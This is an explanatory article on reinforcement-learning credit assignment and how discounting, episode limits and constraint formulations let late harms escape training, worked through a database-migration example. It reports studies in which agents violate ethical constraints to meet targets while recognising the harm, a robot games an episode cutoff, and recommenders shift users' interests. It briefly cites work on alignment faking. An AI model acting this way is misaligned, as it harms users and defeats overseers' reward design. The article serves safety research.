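# Credit assignment for harms that appear long after an agent acts

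## What is credit assignment, and how can a late harm escape it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by letting it act, scoring the results, and shifting it towards the behaviour that earned higher scores. Nobody tells the agent which action was correct. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play Go and Atari games, programs that control robots and, since about 2022, large language models.

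Credit assignment is the part of training that works out how much each past action contributed to a later outcome. This is simple when the score comes straight after the action. When the score comes hundreds of actions later, the learning rule has to connect the two, and if it fails, the outcome has no effect on whether the agent repeats the action that caused it. Failing to credit an action for a good outcome usually slows learning. If the missed outcome is a harm, the agent may settle on the harmful action permanently, because training credited that action only with favourable outcomes.

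### How an agent learns from reward

Training runs in steps. At each step the agent observes the state, a description of its current situation, and picks an action. It then receives the next state and a reward, which is a single number that may be negative. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, and it assigns a probability to each action available in every state. An episode is one bounded run of training that ends when the agent completes the task, fails it, or reaches a step limit. Rewards that come after an episode ends don't count for the actions in it.

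A reward rates only the moment. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone that provides wireless coverage. Hovering over a dense crowd of users earns a high reward now, but the battery is low, and if the drone stays it may soon lose power and fail the mission. Flying off to recharge earns less now and may earn more in total. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of rewards that follows an action:

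Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The sum runs to the end of the episode. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and each additional step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. If γ = 1, a reward counts the same whenever it arrives, but if γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

Chance affects both the environment and the policy, so the same action can lead to different returns, and learning depends on the average. The value function v(s) is the average return from state s when the agent follows its current policy. The action value q(s, a) is the average return when the agent takes action a in that state and follows the policy afterwards. The difference, q(s, a) − v(s), is called the advantage, and it measures how much better or worse the action is than what the agent usually does there. For example, an action that returns 50 on average has an advantage of −10 if the agent averages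 60 from the same state.

Policy-gradient methods turn this comparison into learning. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, a page of teaching material, gives the key idea as pushing up the probabilities of actions that lead to higher return and pushing down the probabilities of those that lead to lower return. Schubert (2022), in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, sets out one of the simplest versions, the REINFORCE algorithm, whose update after each action is

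θ ← θ + α (Gₜ − v(Sₜ)) ∇ ln π(Aₜ | Sₜ)

Here θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy π, usually the weights of a neural network, and α is a small step size. The last term is the direction to move the parameters to make the action just taken, Aₜ, more likely. The bracket is the return that followed minus an estimate of the usual return. If it is positive, the update makes the action more likely in that state, and if it is negative, less likely.

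The bracket is also the only part of the update that depends on the consequences of Aₜ, and it depends on them only through Gₜ. A consequence missing from Gₜ therefore has no effect on the action's probability. Many algorithms replace the observed return with a learned estimate, the critic, but the dependence remains because engineers usually fit the critic to discounted returns. Schubert notes that the critic then has the same drawbacks.

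### Which action deserves the credit?

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, described the problem in 1961, before these algorithms existed, with game-playing programs in mind. A chess program makes a vast number of internal decisions before it wins or loses, and some method has to divide the credit for the result among them. Minsky argued that giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit works only where the decisions are close to independent of one another, and that systems with such independent decisions are weak problem-solvers.

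Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, collect later paraphrases of Minsky's question and find that researchers agree on the informal idea but measure credit in quite different ways. They define credit assignment as estimating an action's influence on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. An action can be part of a successful run without influencing its outcome. In their example, the first choice alone decides whether the agent gets the reward. Every later action in a winning run is optimal, because no alternative would have done better, but none of them contributed to the reward.

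*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, defines an action's influence as the difference between the average outcome when the agent takes the action and the average outcome when it takes a stated alternative. Both cases start from the exact situation before the action, and everything else about the procedure stays the same.

Without discounting, REINFORCE credits every action with everything that came afterwards, whether the action helped, hindered or did nothing. The credit given to irrelevant actions averages out over enough episodes. This is good enough for a proof, but in practice it takes a lot of data. Discounting assumes that recent actions matter more than distant ones, which Schubert observes contradicts the idea of a delayed effect.

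Language-model agents make credit assignment harder because they act for a long time between scores. Zhang describes a typical run as 10 to more than 100 turns of calling tools, browsing pages or editing code, with one score at the end for success or failure. In one software-engineering set-up, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). GRPO, a common algorithm for training such models, gives every token in the run the same advantage. In a failed run, a wrong tool call at turn 3 therefore receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

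### A worked example: migrating a database

Suppose an agent has to move a company's database to a new system and can use a quick method or a careful one. The quick method earns an immediate reward of 10 and has a 30% chance of corrupting data. The careful method earns 8 and has a 5% chance. Corruption carries a penalty of 100 and becomes apparent D steps after the migration. These figures are invented for illustration.

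| Method | Reward now | Expected cost of corruption | Value with every consequence counted | Value if the penalty never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 10 | 0.30 × 100 = 30 | −20 | 10 |
| Careful | 8 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 3 | 8 |

An agent that starts out choosing each method half the time has an average return of −8.5 when every consequence is counted. The quick method has an advantage of −11.5 and the careful one +11.5, so the policy-gradient rule moves the agent towards the careful method. If the penalty is left out, the average return is 9. The quick method then has an advantage of +1 and the careful one −1, so the same rule moves the agent towards the quick method. The algorithm worked correctly on the returns it had, but the company ends up 23 points worse off per migration than it would have been with the careful method.

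Even when every penalty arrives in full, 70% of quick migrations corrupt nothing and return 10, which is more than a careful migration can ever return. Measured against the average return of −8.5, each of those runs counts 18.5 in favor of the quick method. Only the other 30%, which return −90, count against it, by 81.5 each. If the penalty goes missing in those runs, nothing else in the rewards indicates that anything is wrong.

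Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish two kinds of delay. Sometimes an outcome comes late because the agent still has work to do on it, as when it must pick up a key now to open a door later. In delayed reinforcement, the deciding action is over and later decisions make no real difference. The database example is delayed reinforcement. The migration settles whether the data will go bad, and the agent then spends D steps on backups, reports and support tickets that don't affect the outcome. A good learning rule would have to assign the harm to the migration decision rather than to those later steps.

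There are four ways in which the −100 can fail to get there:

- Discounting shrinks it, since every step of delay multiplies the penalty by γ, and past some break-even delay too little remains to outweigh the quick method's 2 extra points.
- The episode ends before the corruption shows, so that no return in that episode includes the cost.
- The penalty falls on the wrong action, for instance on the routine report that the agent happened to be running when the corruption came to light.
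- Nobody notices the corruption, or nobody traces it to the agent that did the migration, and so nobody issues a penalty at all.

The different ways a late harm can escape credit assignment need different fixes. Setting the discount factor γ to 1 doesn't help if the episode ended a week before the data went bad, and a longer episode doesn't help if nobody checks the data. To address penalties assigned to the wrong action, one line of work estimates a hindsight distribution, the probability that the agent had taken an action given an outcome observed later.

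Good records do not always solve the tracing problem either. Zhang proves that a log of what the agent read, what it did and how things turned out can be insufficient to determine even whether an action helps or harms. In the database example, suppose half of all databases have a hidden feature. The agent uses the quick method on exactly those and the careful method on the rest, and no corruption ever appears. It may be that the careful method is always safe and the quick one would have ruined every database without the feature, or that the quick method is always safe and the careful one would have ruined every database with it. More logs of the same kind cannot show which is true. Somebody has to restore the earlier state and try the other method, or have good grounds for treating the agent's choices as unrelated to anything hidden.

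### Agents that know of the harm

The agent described so far learns only from its rewards, so if the penalty never arrives, it cannot represent the quick method as dangerous. But a language model is trained on a great deal of text about corrupted databases before it receives any reward. An agent built on one may be able to explain exactly why the quick method is risky and still use it.

Recent experiments document this second condition. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screens on tasks where a fact about a person makes an otherwise ordinary confirmation harmful. When asked about the relevant pages, the agents could answer PROCEED or STOP. When acting on the same pages, they carried out 18–51% of the harms, and they had answered STOP for 81–89% of the harms they carried out. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*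 (2025) similarly reports that agents broke ethical constraints to hit a performance target and afterwards correctly identified their own actions as unethical. The paper calls this "deliberative misalignment" and distinguishes it from simple ignorance.

"Knowing" is an imprecise word for what these agents do. In *SEAM*, agents answered STOP in 29–45% of harmful tasks when the fact was on the record they were viewing, but in only 2–14% when they had read it several screens earlier in an email. Harmful confirmations also fell by 17–27 points when the fact was on the current record. So part of what looks like disregard is probably a failure to use an earlier fact when acting. That failure cannot explain all of it, because agents that reasoned in writing connected the fact with the action and still confirmed.

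Both experiments measure how agents behave after training, so they do not show whether a missing penalty caused the behaviour. It could have, because an agent can learn from text that corruption is bad and from training that the quick method earns reward, without necessarily connecting the two. Receiving a penalty in training would lead such an agent to give more weight to what it already knew.

Even when credit assignment works perfectly, a harmful method can still be the most rewarding one. Suppose the quick method earned 40 instead of 10. With every consequence counted, it would be worth 10, against 3 for the careful method, and a well-trained agent would go on corrupting three databases in ten. For this sort of reason, the benchmark paper argues that training should make safety requirements limit which strategies an agent can use, instead of treating them as penalties to trade off against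 reward. Credit assignment can make sure that the agent is penalized for a late harm, but whoever sets the penalty determines whether it is large enough.

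## How much does discounting shrink a late harm?

A penalty of 100 that arrives D steps after an action lowers that action's return by 100γᴰ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a common default, the reduction is 37 after 100 steps and 0.004 after 1,000.

The usual measure of how far ahead an agent looks when it discounts future rewards is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). This is the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, and also the return of an agent that earns 1 point at every step forever. The effective horizon is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. The weights fall gradually, with no sharp cut-off at the horizon. A reward one effective horizon away keeps a little over a third of its weight, and one five horizons away keeps less than 1%.

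### The break-even delay

If the expected corruption costs in the database example arrive D steps after the migration, the discounted values of the two methods are

quick: 10 − 30γᴰ
careful: 8 − 5γᴰ

The quick method comes out ahead when 25γᴰ falls below 2, which means γᴰ < 0.08, or D > ln 0.08 / ln γ.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Weight of a penalty of 100 after 100 steps | Weight after 1,000 steps | Break-even delay (steps) |
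|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.003 | practically 0 | 24 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37 | 0.004 | 251 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 90 | 37 | 2,524 |

The break-even delay is about 2.5 effective horizons in every row. This is the natural logarithm of 25/2, the ratio of the extra harm to the extra reward, so the severity of a harm matters much less than its delay. If the harm from corruption were 1,000 instead of 100, the break-even delay at γ = 0.99 would rise only from 251 steps to 480.

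An engineer could compensate for discounting by raising the penalty. For corruption that appears after 1,000 steps, the penalty at γ = 0.99 would have to be about 185,000. But the engineer would need to know the delay in advance. If the same penalty arrived immediately, even the careful method would have an expected return below −9,000, and the agent would learn to avoid migrations.

The amount of discounting also depends on what counts as a step. The software-engineering agents in Zhang's survey used about 2,000 tokens a turn. If γ = 0.999 applies once per turn, a harm 60 turns later keeps 94% of its weight. If it applies once per token, the break-even delay of 2,524 steps is little more than one turn.

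### Why engineers discount anyway

A return that reaches far ahead is noisy because it includes many chance events unrelated to the action. If every reward carries independent noise of variance σ², the return in a task that never ends has variance σ²/(1 − γ²), where γ is the discount factor. That is about 50σ² at γ = 0.99 and 500σ² at γ = 0.999, so the agent needs roughly ten times as much experience at the higher γ to estimate an action's value equally well.

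Discounting also makes learning converge. A critic usually updates its estimate for one state from the next reward plus γ times its estimate for the next state. Pignatelli and colleagues describe this update as a γ-contraction, which means each full round of exact updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Cutting the error to 1% of its starting size takes up to 44 rounds at γ = 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and 4,603 at 0.999. At γ = 1 this guarantee no longer holds, although learning can still converge if every episode ends.

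When data are scarce, a low γ can keep the agent from fitting noise. *AdaGamma* (2026) describes a growing body of work that treats discounting as regularisation in this sense. *OPRIDE* (2026), a method for learning from people's preferences between recorded behaviours, lowers γ for the data points whose value estimates vary most. This is a sensible protection against overestimated rewards, but it could work badly for rare harms. A choice that usually turns out fine but is occasionally disastrous produces highly variable estimates, so the rule might shorten the horizon for the data points where harm is possible.

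Raising γ makes planning and learning slower. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) note in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* that one standard planning algorithm needs a number of iterations that grows with 1/(1 − γ). For some methods that learn without knowing the rules of the environment, the corresponding bound grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the first bound by 10 and the second by 1,000.

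Those are worst-case bounds, and results in practice are more mixed. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that deep reinforcement learning is generally steadier with a lower γ than with γ = 1, even if the true objective has no discount. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trained a network to adjust a search algorithm while it ran. With a rescaled reward, γ = 0.9998 and γ = 1 were the two most robust settings on three of four problem sizes. On another measure, the default of 0.99 with a different reward did best. So a high γ can work, but it may need a reward designed to suit it.

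### Preference or computational device?

*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) distinguishes discounting that is part of the problem from discounting that engineers add. Discounting is part of the problem if rewards lose value over time, as money does under inflation, or if something outside the agent's control may end the process. If each step has a probability of 1 − γ of being the last, the discounted return equals the expected undiscounted total up to the end.

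*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that economists treat the discount factor as a fact about someone's willingness to give up present benefits for future ones, while engineers in reinforcement learning often treat it as a setting to tune.

Neither justification applies easily to harms. The company in the database example doesn't think corruption is 92% less bad because it appears 251 steps later. The argument from random endings works only if the ending also prevents the harm. Shutting down a robot stops its earnings and any further damage, but shutting down the agent after the migration does not repair the data. Using the same γ for earnings and harms treats the shutdown as if it repaired the data.

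It can be reasonable to give a late harm less weight because someone may find and fix the bad data before they cause any trouble, and the chance of this may grow with the delay. But engineers would then need to estimate how quickly people find such faults, and a γ chosen to stabilise the critic isn't based on that estimate. Engineers can also choose a low discount factor for safety, and some researchers favour training with γ = 0 so that agents have no incentive to plan for later rewards.

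### Objectives without a fixed discount

The simplest alternative is to set γ = 1 and stop counting at a fixed step H. Penalties that arrive by step H then count in full, and later ones don't count. The variance of the return grows with H, so counting 10,000 steps equally gives about 20 times the variance of discounting at γ = 0.999.

Average reward drops both the discount and the fixed endpoint:

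g(π) = lim (1/T) E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T] as T → ∞

Here E is the average over chance. This measure handles recurring harms well. Suppose the agent migrates a database every 100 steps, forever. The quick method averages −0.2 points per step and the careful method averages 0.03. The delay D doesn't change these averages, because every penalty eventually enters the sum.

However, a one-off harm has no effect on the long-run average. If the agent migrates a single database and then does unrelated work forever, the formula divides the penalty of 100 by an ever larger T, so its contribution tends to zero. The same happens to the extra 2 points for the quick method, so the two methods tie, and they would still tie if the penalty were a million. The harm counts only if it permanently lowers the agent's reward per step afterwards.

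This limits a well-known argument for average reward. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) recommends average reward for tasks that never end, arguing that discounting does not define which policy is best when an agent can only approximate the best one. It also argues that raising γ towards 1 does not fix the problems of discounting in these tasks. *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) shows why γ can be irrelevant in such tasks. If the objective weights each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run, the discounted objective equals the average reward multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), so every γ ranks the policies identically. The agent visits the migration once and never returns, so the migration has zero long-run weight at every γ. For a one-off harm, this objective is worse than an ordinary discounted return with a high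 γ.

Blackwell optimality does distinguish the two methods. A policy is Blackwell optimal if some threshold γ_Bw below 1 exists such that the policy has the highest discounted value, from every state, for all γ between γ_Bw and 1. To see how this differs from average reward, Dewanto and Gallagher split the discounted value as follows:

v_γ(π) = g(π)/(1 − γ) + b(π) + e(π, γ)

The first term is the average reward, g, multiplied by the effective horizon. The second is the bias, b, which contains gains and losses that do not recur. The last term tends to zero as γ approaches 1. For the single migration, g is zero with either method, while b is −20 for the quick method and 3 for the careful one. The careful method is therefore Blackwell optimal, however long the delay.

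The threshold still depends on the delay, D. In this example it is 0.08^(1/D), which is 0.99 for a delay of about 250 steps and 0.99975 for 10,000. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every problem with finitely many states and actions has a discount factor above which any optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. An engineer who knew this threshold could find a Blackwell-optimal policy by running an ordinary discounted algorithm with a discount factor just above it. But the threshold can be extremely close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues cite examples with n states in which the effective horizon at the threshold is on the order of 2^(n/3), or about a million steps for 60 states. Blackwell optimality is a good definition of taking late harm seriously, but computing a Blackwell-optimal policy is rarely practical.

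Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + κt), so the weight falls more and more slowly as the delay grows. With κ = 0.01, the weight at first shrinks about as fast as under exponential discounting with γ = 0.99, but the break-even delay in the database example is 1,150 steps instead of 251. Severity also affects the break-even delay much more than it does under exponential discounting, and a penalty ten times as large raises it to 12,400 steps.

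The drawback is that the agent's preferences can change as an action comes closer. Suppose κ = 0.01 and corruption appears 2,000 steps after the migration. If the agent chooses 1,000 steps before the migration, the penalty has 35% of the weight of the immediate reward, and the agent prefers the careful method. If it chooses at the moment of migration, the penalty has under 5% of the reward's weight, and the agent prefers the quick method. An agent could therefore plan a careful migration and then carry out a quick one. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) treats such reversals as a feature of human and animal behaviour that exponential discounting cannot represent, but in a safety setting they look more like a defect.

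Engineers can also use several discount rates at once. *AdaGamma* covers methods that raise γ over time, so that distant rewards count for more, and methods that let γ depend on the state. Either could reduce how much discounting shrinks a known late harm, if someone knew which states needed a higher γ.

### A separate limit on harm

Another approach is to take harm out of the reward. A constrained decision process gives the agent a second signal, the cost, with its own discount factor γ_c and its own limit ξ. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the most popular version:

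maximise E[Σ γ_rᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γ_cᵗ cₜ] ≤ ξ

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t. A high reward no longer lets the agent exceed the limit. The quick method would have to meet the same limit whether it earned 40 points or 4,000.

A discounted limit can still permit late harm. Let corruption have a cost of 1 and set ξ = 0.1, so the company tolerates a 10% chance of corruption. Without discounting, the careful method's expected cost of 0.05 is within the limit, but the quick method's 0.30 exceeds it. With discounting, the quick method's expected cost is 0.30γ_cᴰ, which meets the limit once γ_cᴰ falls to one third. This happens at a delay of 110 steps if γ_c = 0.99, and 1,099 steps if γ_c = 0.999. The agent can then use the quick method and satisfy its safety constraint, even though it still corrupts 30% of databases.

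Separating cost from reward helps with delay only if engineers also discount the two differently. Wachi and colleagues point out that when the cost discount γ_c equals the reward discount γ_r, the cost can go back into the reward with a multiplier, and one ordinary value function covers both. Setting γ_c = 1 removes the distortion within an episode but makes the cost estimates noisier. The reward estimates stay as stable as before, which is an advantage over raising γ for both.

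Even without discounting, a limit of this kind applies only on average. An agent could use the quick method for a fifth of its migrations and the careful one for the rest, and its expected harm would be exactly 0.1.

Trained agents may also exceed their safety limits for reasons unrelated to delay. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) tested two standard constrained algorithms on a simulated lane-keeping task, where the harm of leaving the lane shows up within seconds. One algorithm stayed within the safety limits in 30% of episodes and the other in 64%. Their own method, which corrects each action so that a safe recovery remains possible, did so in 100%. They attribute the difference to the lack of formal guarantees in the standard methods.

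### Asking whether failure ever happens

Reachability objectives track whether the agent ever enters an unsafe state, instead of summing harm over time. Wachi and colleagues write this as an undiscounted limit on the probability of at least one failure during the episode, so a failure at the last step counts as much as one at the first. This problem is hard to solve directly, so researchers often limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead, which is never smaller than the probability of failure. That substitution is safe only without discounting, because at γ = 0.99 a 30% chance of failure 1,000 steps away adds only about 0.00001 to the sum.

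Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, start from the probability that the agent never fails. The learning rule for this probability generally lacks the contraction property, so they introduce a discounted version, which is the probability that no failure happens before a random stopping time. Each step has a probability of 1 − γ of being the last. They prove that for any fixed policy, the discounted value approaches the true probability of never failing as γ approaches 1.

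For the proof to work, the discount γ must be so close to 1 that 1 − γ is small compared with 1/T, where T is a time by which nearly all the failures that will ever happen have happened. For a single harm with probability p and delay D, the discounted value is 1 − pγᴰ. At γ = 0.99 and a delay of 1,000 steps, the quick migration has a safety value of 0.99999, although its true chance of never failing is 0.70. The limit theorem is correct, but an agent trained at one particular γ can still be badly wrong about late failures. The theorem also doesn't show that the policy with the best discounted value is the safest in the limit.

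If the agent maximises safety alone, it prefers the careful method at every delay D, since 0.05γᴰ is always less than 0.30γᴰ. The discounted safety value therefore keeps the safety ranking that a mixed objective loses. The ranking can reverse when the methods fail at different times. If the careful method's failures appeared at once and the quick method's appeared 179 steps later, the quick method would have the higher safety value at γ = 0.99.

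Other reachability methods measure how bad the worst future moment will be. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, use a safety signal ℓ that is positive when a robot violates a constraint, and define the value of a state as the largest ℓ that will ever follow. The standard discounted version is

V(x) = (1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ max{ℓ(x), V(x′)}

where x′ is the next state. Suppose a failure is unavoidable, with ℓ = −1 for D steps and +1 from then on. The true value is +1, but the formula gives 2γᴰ − 1. At γ = 0.99 this is negative for any failure at least 69 steps away, so the robot counts as safe when it is certain to fail.

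Chen and colleagues note that the formula needs γ below 1 for stable training and close to 1 for accuracy. Their method uses separate parameters for stability and accuracy. It takes the worst signal over a random number of actual steps, and uses the critic's estimate of what follows only some of the time. On simulated and real humanoid robots, the method identified unsafe states and safety margins better than the one-step method did. In its main setting, it looked ahead about 100 steps on average, which is long enough for a fall or a collision but would still be too short for the database.

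*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) constructs a value whose size changes with discounting while the boundary between safe and unsafe states stays in place. Yun and colleagues prove a related result for systems without randomness. Their value is βᴺ if the agent safely reaches a known safe region in N steps, where β is the discount factor, and zero if it never does, so any positive value means that a safe route exists. But a neural network has to learn an approximation of this value, and at β = 0.99 a safe route of 1,000 steps has a value of about 0.00004, which is hard to tell from zero.

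A bounded horizon avoids the shrinkage that discounting causes. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) computes its safety values over a fixed number of steps, so it needs no discount to keep them from diverging.

### Discounting in language-model training

GRPO gives every token in a run the same advantage, so it applies no discount within the run, which corresponds to γ = 1 with a finite horizon. Other algorithms let developers choose γ. Developers publish few such details about their largest models, so it is unclear how common it is to train them without a discount.

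Without discounting, the length of the episode limits how late a harm can appear and still count, as the effective horizon did before. Suppose an agent migrates the database at the start of a 100-step run. If corruption appears at step 99 and the score reflects it, the careful method is 23 points better. If it appears at step 101, the quick method is 2 points better, and no choice of γ changes that.

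## What happens to harm that arrives after the episode ends?

When an episode stops at step 100, the reason it stopped determines whether a harm at step 101 can still affect training. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning, distinguishes two reasons. An episode terminates when the agent reaches a state after which no more rewards are possible, and it is truncated when time runs out although the agent could have carried on. In a motor race, an agent whose episodes terminate after a set number of laps should drive for exactly that many laps. If a time limit truncates the episodes instead, the agent should drive as if the race went on.

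A learning algorithm counts the future as zero after termination. After truncation it can add an estimate of what would have followed. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write the value of state s at step t as

v(s) = E[Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γ^(T−t−1)R_T + γ^(T−t)v(S_T)]

where T is the time limit and S_T is the state at the cut-off. In practice the critic supplies v(S_T).

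Suppose a time limit stops the database agent after 100 steps and corruption appears at step 150, with γ = 1. An accurate critic would estimate the future reward at −30 after a quick migration and −5 after a careful one, which restores the full 23-point gap between the methods. Even a poor critic could be good enough, because the agent prefers the careful method when the two estimates differ by more than 2 points.

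However, the critic can learn about corruption only from episodes that include it. If every episode starts with the migration and stops at step 100, the data never contains a penalty for corruption, and the estimate at the cut-off is just the network's extrapolation. Pardo and colleagues note that their method needs reliable predictions, and they recommend starting episodes from varied states. If some episodes started at step 80 with a database that the agent had already migrated, they would include the corruption at step 150. The critic could then pass the penalty back to step 100, and from there to the migration. Short episodes could therefore carry a penalty across a very long delay, but only if someone keeps the old databases and starts new episodes from them.

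The state at the cut-off must also show which method the agent used. If the two databases look the same at step 100, the critic assigns both the average value, which is −17.5 if the agent uses each method half the time. The quick method is then worth −7.5 and the careful one −9.5, so the agent still learns to use the quick method.

Estimates at the cut-off can work very well where these conditions hold. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours. The critic could learn to predict falls because they are common in early training and the robot's posture gives warning of them, whereas corrupted data may give no warning.

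When the objective covers only rewards up to the time limit, an agent that knows how much time is left can exploit the cutoff. In another experiment, the same robot learned to throw itself forward just before the end of a 300-step episode to gain distance, since the fall would come too late to count. Pardo and colleagues also describe a minimal example with two states. Jumping from the first to the second earns 1 point, and every step spent in the second costs 1 point, so the best policy is to wait until the last step to jump.

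Marking an episode as terminated can hide a late harm even when the software works as intended. An engineer might reasonably end the database episode when the agent reports that the migration is complete. The algorithm then sets the value of all future rewards to zero, although the company will keep using the database for years.

### How long are training episodes in 2026?

Published episodes for language-model agents last hours. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reproduce the results of research papers, which can take more than 12 hours. They considered training on complete runs infeasible, so they stopped each run at a timeout, such as 2 hours, and lengthened the timeout in stages. A second model judged the code as it stood at the timeout. The training formula includes no estimate of later rewards, so anything that would have gone wrong after the timeout does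 not affect training.

Companies disclose little about their largest models. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, gave a rough upper limit on the length of training episodes in a December 2025 interview, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published in June 2026. He ruled out training on year-long runs and said that "maybe" it would be "a week or a month at most". Shah was giving an expectation and stressed that he wasn't speaking for Google DeepMind, but the host, Wiblin, presents it in his written summary as current practice, "over a week at most". OpenAI wrote in July 2026 of models that may act for hours, days or even weeks, but this describes how long they can run in use, which may differ from the length of their training episodes.

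Episodes will probably get longer. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* predicts that labs will move to tasks whose feedback takes hours or days, such as scientific and robotics work. But an episode would have to last six months to include a harm that takes six months to appear. That is about 2,200 times as long as a two-hour episode, and six times as long as Shah's upper figure of a month.

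Simulation can shorten the wait. *Scaling to Long Horizons* (Taylor and Taylor, 2026), a talk by the leaders of the company General Reasoning, describes a test in which agents bet on a full season of Premier League football using historical data. The results already exist, so nobody has to wait a year for them. An engineer could similarly move a test database's clock forward six months, but would find only the faults that someone had built into the simulation.

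### A planner that earns nothing

Some agents simulate the next k steps after each option and choose the option with the highest total reward. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) shows that language-model agents do better with this method than when they choose each step by how plausible it looks. The paper also proves that for any lookahead k shorter than the episode, there is an environment in which the planner earns nothing.

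The environment is a chain of segments, each k + 1 steps long. At the start of a segment, the agent chooses between a good action and a decoy. Either choice leads to k steps with no reward. On the next step, the agent receives R_max, the largest reward available, if it chose the good action, and nothing if it chose the decoy. The next segment then starts in either case.

The planner adds up only k rewards, so it values both actions at zero. It breaks the tie with a fixed score for how good each action looks, and the proof sets that score to favour the decoy. The same tie comes up in every segment. In an episode of H steps, the planner therefore falls short of the best policy by

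R_max × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With H = 101, k = 9 and rewards of 100, there are ten segments and the planner loses 1,000 points. Planning again at every step doesn't help, because by the time the reward comes into view, the agent has already chosen its path.

This worst case depends on the rigged tie-break. A planner that broke ties at random would earn half the maximum on average, and one that looked a single step further would earn all of it. But the construction can also work without a tie. If the decoy gives a slightly larger immediate reward, every planner with that lookahead prefers it. In the database example, the quick method likewise earns 2 more points immediately, and the corruption comes after the planner's lookahead ends.

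A limited lookahead also misses more than a fixed episode of similar length. Suppose corruption appears 30 steps after a migration. In a 100-step training episode, only migrations after step 70 go unpenalized. A planner that looks 20 steps ahead misses the corruption from every migration. Adding a critic's estimate at the end of the lookahead could fix this, as it can at a timeout, if the critic has learned about the harm.

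### Influence on later episodes

An agent can also change the conditions of its later episodes. A recommender system might shift what its users like, and a chatbot might make its users more dependent on it. Whether training rewards this depends on easily missed details.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode" in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, part of his 2023 report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training. The "intuitive episode" is any natural unit that engineers choose, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The "incentivized episode" is the period over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. Engineers may assume that the two are the same when they aren't.

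Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a simple test for this. An agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current and previous choices:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating on the current step. But an agent that always defects earns −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Cooperation stands for any sacrifice an agent makes now for better conditions later. Krueger and colleagues set γ = 0, which in effect makes each step its own episode, and checked whether the agents still learned to cooperate.

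Agents that learned by the ordinary policy-gradient rule defected, as intended, because that rule did not respond to the incentive to shape the future. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. An agent that habitually cooperates arrives at each step in better conditions, so it scores higher and is copied. As a result, large populations often learned to cooperate, although each agent's own learning rule still ignored the future.

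Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, failed in three of five runs even without a population, with agents in those runs cooperating about 80–90% of the time. An agent that mostly repeats itself usually cooperates after cooperating and defects after defecting. It therefore compares a value of 0 for cooperating with −0.5 for defecting, and cooperation no longer looks worse.

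A simulated news recommender gave similar results. Showing users a type of article made them more interested in it, and users who disliked what they saw visited less. Recommenders trained with population-based training predicted clicks more accurately than those trained the ordinary way, but they also changed users' interests faster and further. This difference appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that more capable systems may be more likely to find strategies that change users. Users' interests also drifted under ordinary training, so an agent can change people without any incentive to do so.

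Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating agents between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one agent's sacrifice went to another. This reduced cooperation to near-baseline levels in the simple tests, with some exceptions at around 20%, but did not work well in the recommender. Removing these links between episodes could also remove a way for late penalties to reach agents. If a database agent later had to work with the data it had corrupted, its scores would fall, and selection across episodes could favour careful agents, though it would also favour agents that made their users easier to please.

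### Goals that reach beyond the episode

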